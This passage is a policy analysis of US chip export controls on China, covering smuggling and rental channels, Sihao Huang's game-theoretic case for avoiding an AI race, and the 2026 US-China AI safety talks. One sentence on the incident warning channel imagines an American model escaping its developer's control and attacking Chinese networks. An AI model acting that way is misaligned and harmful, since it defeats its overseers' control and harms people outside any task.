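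The conditions are strict on paper. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. The exporter may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

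The case for selling chips to China follows from the argument that the controls backfire. Sales would bring Nvidia revenue and keep Chinese engineers on its software. If China relied on American chips, the US could also cut off its supply later. Selling slightly outdated chips might bring all these benefits and still leave American developers ahead.

These benefits depend on American chips replacing Chinese ones. At present they mostly do not, because Huawei makes so few chips that it can sell them all anyway, so an imported H200 adds to China's total compute. Beijing's treatment of the H20 also suggests that it will not let companies stay dependent on American chips for long. Sellers also cannot take chips back. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who wrote with Sihao Huang about DeepSeek, wrote for CNAS that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them. A company that rents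 out chips still earns money and keeps customers used to American software, but it can also end the contract. The case for selling would improve if Huawei could supply the whole Chinese market, because an American sale would then take a customer from Huawei.

Under the January 2026 rule, however, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China gets case-by-case review. If it wants to put the same chips in Malaysia, where American officials could cut off access more easily, its application still faces a presumption of denial.

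### Which channel matters most

The estimates cover different things and periods, so the conversions below are rough. They convert dollar values at $34,000 to $50,000 a chip and treat the H200 as equal to the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed.

| Channel | Period | Original figure | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling (Sihao Huang) | Up to July 2024 | Close to $1 billion | 20,000–29,000 |
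| Smuggling (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Up to 140,000, fewer if many were A100s |
| Smuggling through Malaysia (Juniewicz) | 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | 64,000–95,000 |
| Federal cases (Faisal) | Filed November 2025 to October 2026 | $974 million | 19,000–29,000 |
| Legal H200 sales (Grunewald) | December 2025 to November 2026 | 40,000 chips | 40,000 |
| Remote access (ServerNews) | 2026 | 1 million H100 equivalents | 1 million |

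On these numbers, remote access is easily the largest channel in 2026. The estimate is second-hand, but even if it is several times too high, remote access would still exceed the CNAS median for a year of smuggling. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Smuggling looked less important in 2024. In a comparison with legal H20s and Huawei's chips, CNAS estimated that smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. CNAS did not include rented chips in that comparison, and Sihao Huang did not mention them when he listed China's sources of compute the same year.

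Remote access is also the easiest of the large channels to close, because a big data centre is hard to hide and its owner wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Smuggled chips keep working for years, even if US rules change. Companies that lose their rented chips in 2027 will have more reason to pay smugglers, and rental prices in China should show whether smugglers can meet the demand. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. If the rental price in China now rises sharply, the new rule is probably working.

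## What a computing lead can do for safety and peace

Even with smuggled and rented chips, Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Sihao Huang thinks this lead could help keep the two countries out of an AI race in which both neglect safety. In his hypothetical military example, an AI weapon reacts in a tenth of a second, while a human operator needs minutes, but the weapon sometimes kills its own users or the wrong people. If China deploys such a weapon, the United States may have to do the same, although neither government wants a weapon that could start a war by accident.

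In July 2024 Huang told 80,000 Hours that there are three main ways to avoid such a race. One is to get so far ahead that the rival cannot compete. Another is to coordinate, with commitments that would still hold if the gap closed. The third, which he thinks people underrate, is to convince the rival that losing would not be ruinous because the winner would share the benefits.

Huang said the export controls had let the United States slow down and regulate its own AI without worrying that China was close behind. But he also said in the interview that the US still had no comprehensive AI law, and that an engineer at Google DeepMind probably thinks more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Baidu. A lead over China does not stop American companies from racing each other, and the time it gives the government to regulate helps only if the government uses it. By late 2026 the lead had also shrunk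 to three to eight months on most measures, so a longer pause for safety would use it up.

American officials now tend to treat the lead as something to protect. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

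Huang compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. He gave no numbers, but some invented ones make his remedies easier to follow. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
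| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the US gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the US in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1, though each would get 3 if both held back.

Huang's first remedy is issue linkage, or tying agreement on one matter to agreement on another. Suppose the two countries also have a trade deal worth 2 to each that lasts only while both show restraint in AI. Mutual restraint is now worth 5 to each, compared with 4 for a lone racer, so neither side gains by breaking the agreement first. But a side that expects the other to race should still race, because it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint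 is the better choice only when *p* is above one half.

Each side therefore needs some assurance about the other, which verification can provide. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer half the time, early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that both get 1. This reduces both the expected gain from cheating and the expected loss from showing restraint when the other side cheats. With the trade deal still in place, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* is above one sixth.

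Benefit-sharing could remove the incentive to race. If a country that raced alone were certain to give 2 of its 4 points to the other side, it would keep only 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. A country whose rival raced would get 2 by holding back, more than the 1 it would get by racing too. Both sides would then hold back even without a trade deal. But a country that had won a decisive lead in AI would need little from the loser and could keep all 4 points. Huang asked for credible ways to share such a windfall and suggested, as an early signal, helping poorer countries use AI. He did not describe an institution that could make the winner share.

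Huang wanted ways to verify whether the other side was building an AI system above an agreed threshold or with particular capabilities. His precedent was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Its purpose was to compare methods of measuring the size of a test, although Huang described it as a check on stockpiles. AI is harder to check because a training run produces nothing like the seismic waves that let scientists detect a nuclear test from another continent. But a very large run needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide, so verification is most realistic for the biggest models.

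Besides issue linkage and verification, Huang suggested matched safety commitments, which he summed up as "we do more safety, you do more safety". Chinese companies would accept an expanded version of the voluntary commitments that American developers had made to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, letting outsiders evaluate them and telling the government about hazards. American companies would adopt any useful commitments that China asked of its own developers. Neither text proposes trading chips for safety promises. Huang also wanted China to set up a central body for AI safety, since several ministries claimed to be in charge.

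These commitments are a sensible place to start because they require little trust. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities benefits from the results even if its rivals test nothing. A promise not to train a more powerful model requires more trust, because a company that keeps it may fall behind if a rival cheats.

### Dangerous AI behind the frontier

Huang gave several reasons why the United States should talk to China even if China is far behind. One is that Chinese engineers who download or steal an American model can remove its safeguards or build it into a larger system. He thought the three or four American companies at the frontier might not withstand a determined cyberattack by a state. Another reason is that some dangerous systems need little compute. His examples included biological design tools and systems built only for cyberattacks, which he suggested might not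 need the general reasoning of a large language model.

Chinese regulation was not designed to catch such systems. The rules on generative AI that China's internet regulator issued in 2023 cover models that companies offer to the public, but not those they train and use internally. Their main purpose is to control information. Huang still saw an opportunity, because the same agencies could add tests for dangerous abilities to their existing checks for political content.

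In 2024 Huang worried about American companies giving away models such as Meta's Llama. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and export controls cannot recall a model after its release. With a computing lead, American developers and agencies usually see a dangerous new ability first, which gives them some months to repair vulnerable software before the ability becomes freely available. That benefit is small when the lead is short, and it does little against a biological tool that China could already train.

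### How China might react to American dominance

Huang warned that a computing lead could be dangerous if it were too large. He imagined the year 2040, when AI is close to human ability in almost every field and can do AI research. The chips that trained it could also run a vast number of copies, so progress might become extremely fast once a government allowed it. If the United States were about to allow this, he said, a Chinese leader might conclude that America would dominate forever and launch a nuclear attack to prevent it.

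A deliberate nuclear strike seems unlikely while deterrence works. American submarines would survive it and could destroy China in return. To order a strike, a Chinese leader would have to think that American dominance was worse than that destruction, or that AI was about to make China's own nuclear weapons useless. Beijing has less drastic options, such as sabotaging data centres or moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. These could still lead to war. Huang called his scenario a very particular case of the wider problem that sudden shifts in power make international politics unstable.

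This fits awkwardly with his first way to avoid a race. He wants the United States to be so far ahead that China cannot compete, but he also fears what China might do if it came to believe it could not compete. One can reconcile the two by distinguishing a lead in chips from permanent dominance. A lead in chips grows slowly, and China can hope to close it in the 2030s. The danger comes when the leader is about to make its advantage irreversible, so the United States would have to use the years before then to agree with other countries on how to make that decision. Huang suggested that several countries should share control of the decision, and that nobody should act until they agreed. He wanted India and Mozambique to be included as well as China.

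An American government seems unlikely to accept this after years of widening the gap, because it would have to give others a veto just when its advantage was most valuable. Huang also did not say how large a lead would reassure Washington without frightening Beijing, and there may be no lead that does both. The gap is only a few months, so a first strike is a less immediate danger than an ordinary race.

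### The argument Beijing makes to developing countries

Huang acknowledged that the controls give China a diplomatic argument. In October 2023, before an audience from more than 100 developing countries, China announced an initiative that called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI. At the United Nations, China accused an unnamed developed country of seeking hegemony by forming small clubs around new technologies. Huang took this as a reference to the United States and its export controls.

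Huang agreed that access to AI matters, but doubted that China was a good champion of poorer countries, given the surveillance technology it had exported. He proposed that the United States help those countries use AI while warning them about dangerous systems. The United States has since made this harder by requiring licences, in November 2026, for chips going to Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries. Their governments can reasonably doubt that they will share in the benefits of AI later when they need permission to buy the hardware now.

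Beijing has also weakened its own argument, because it can no longer object to technology controls in principle. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts open-source technology and does not cover access through websites or apps, so developing countries could still use most Chinese AI.

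### Whether the controls ruin the talks

Critics say the controls destroy the trust that AI talks need. Verification would require China to show where its large data centres are and which chips they contain, and American officials could use that information to trace smugglers and write new restrictions. A Chinese company that reported a serious accident would also risk having the information used against it. Former American officials support the talks partly for the insight they offer into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, and this gives Beijing a reason to disclose less.

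The controls may also weaken verification. If Chinese developers rented American chips or bought them openly, American companies would know roughly how much compute they had. The more those developers rely on Huawei or smugglers, the less anyone outside China knows about their compute. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023) warned that broad bans could damage American companies' market dominance and so weaken an important means of governing AI.

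The events of 2026 count against the simplest version of this criticism, which is that China will not talk while the controls last. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two countries agreed on a new round of AI safety talks. On 20 September Bessent proposed that each warn the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had pressed harder for changes to the chip controls than for anything else, but that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not on the agenda. China still agreed to the warning channel, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced on 26 September, along with a regular dialogue whose next round would take place in November.

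The United States restricted remote access on 16 November. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing has its own reasons to want coordination. Huang had pointed out that accidents are especially dangerous for authoritarian governments, as the Soviet Union learned from Chernobyl and China from Covid. During the Cold War, Western countries similarly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the negotiations on nuclear arms, although the Soviet Union had never depended on American chips as Chinese AI companies did.

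The talks may also have survived because both governments want to keep the truce in their trade war, which the September summit extended until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip restrictions could still strain the improved relationship.

The agreements so far also require little trust. A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, and Beijing thought the attack was deliberate. The channel does not limit what either side may build. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two months after Bessent's proposal, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

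玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, goes further and asks for a shared definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report. An agreement on these points would be a much better test of the critics' argument, because each side would have to disclose things it would rather hide.

The Shenzhen summit produced one promise close to Huang's military example. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a human involved. He mentioned no way to check this. An inspector could confirm that a weapon waits for a human order, but its owner could change the software the next day. Bessent's emphasis on major operations also leaves some doubt about whether the agreement covers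 small, fast engagements, where Huang thought the pressure to automate would be greatest.

The two governments also have not made AI safety and trade depend on each other in the way Huang meant. They discuss both at the same summits, but neither has said publicly that it would end the trade truce if the other broke a promise on AI.

### Selling chips while staying ahead

Some supporters of chip sales agree that the United States should stay ahead but think it can do so while selling to China. They argue that total compute is what matters, and that the volume cap in the January 2026 rule and the limits on newer chips would keep the United States well ahead. They also think sales would give China less reason to feel threatened and more to lose if relations broke down. Huang and Drexel's 2023 idea of selling chips with built-in limits on their use had a similar aim.

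This is a reasonable argument about the race between the two countries, but a weaker one about dangerous models. Whether China can train such a model depends on how much compute it has, regardless of the American total. Even if American companies had 20 times as many chips, a Chinese cluster of 100,000 H200s running at 40 percent of its rated speed could match the training run of xAI's Grok 3 in a little over three months. The sellers also assume that China wants to buy. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips.

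Others would relax the controls themselves in return for promises on safety. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against relying on the controls in this way. One problem is that China could break its promises once it had the chips.

Rented chips would suit Huang's idea of issue linkage much better than sold ones, because the owner can cut off access to them. In principle, the United States could license large data centres abroad to serve Chinese companies for as long as China allowed agreed safety inspections. The November 2026 rule gives Washington the legal power to do something like this, but so far it has used that power only to restrict access.
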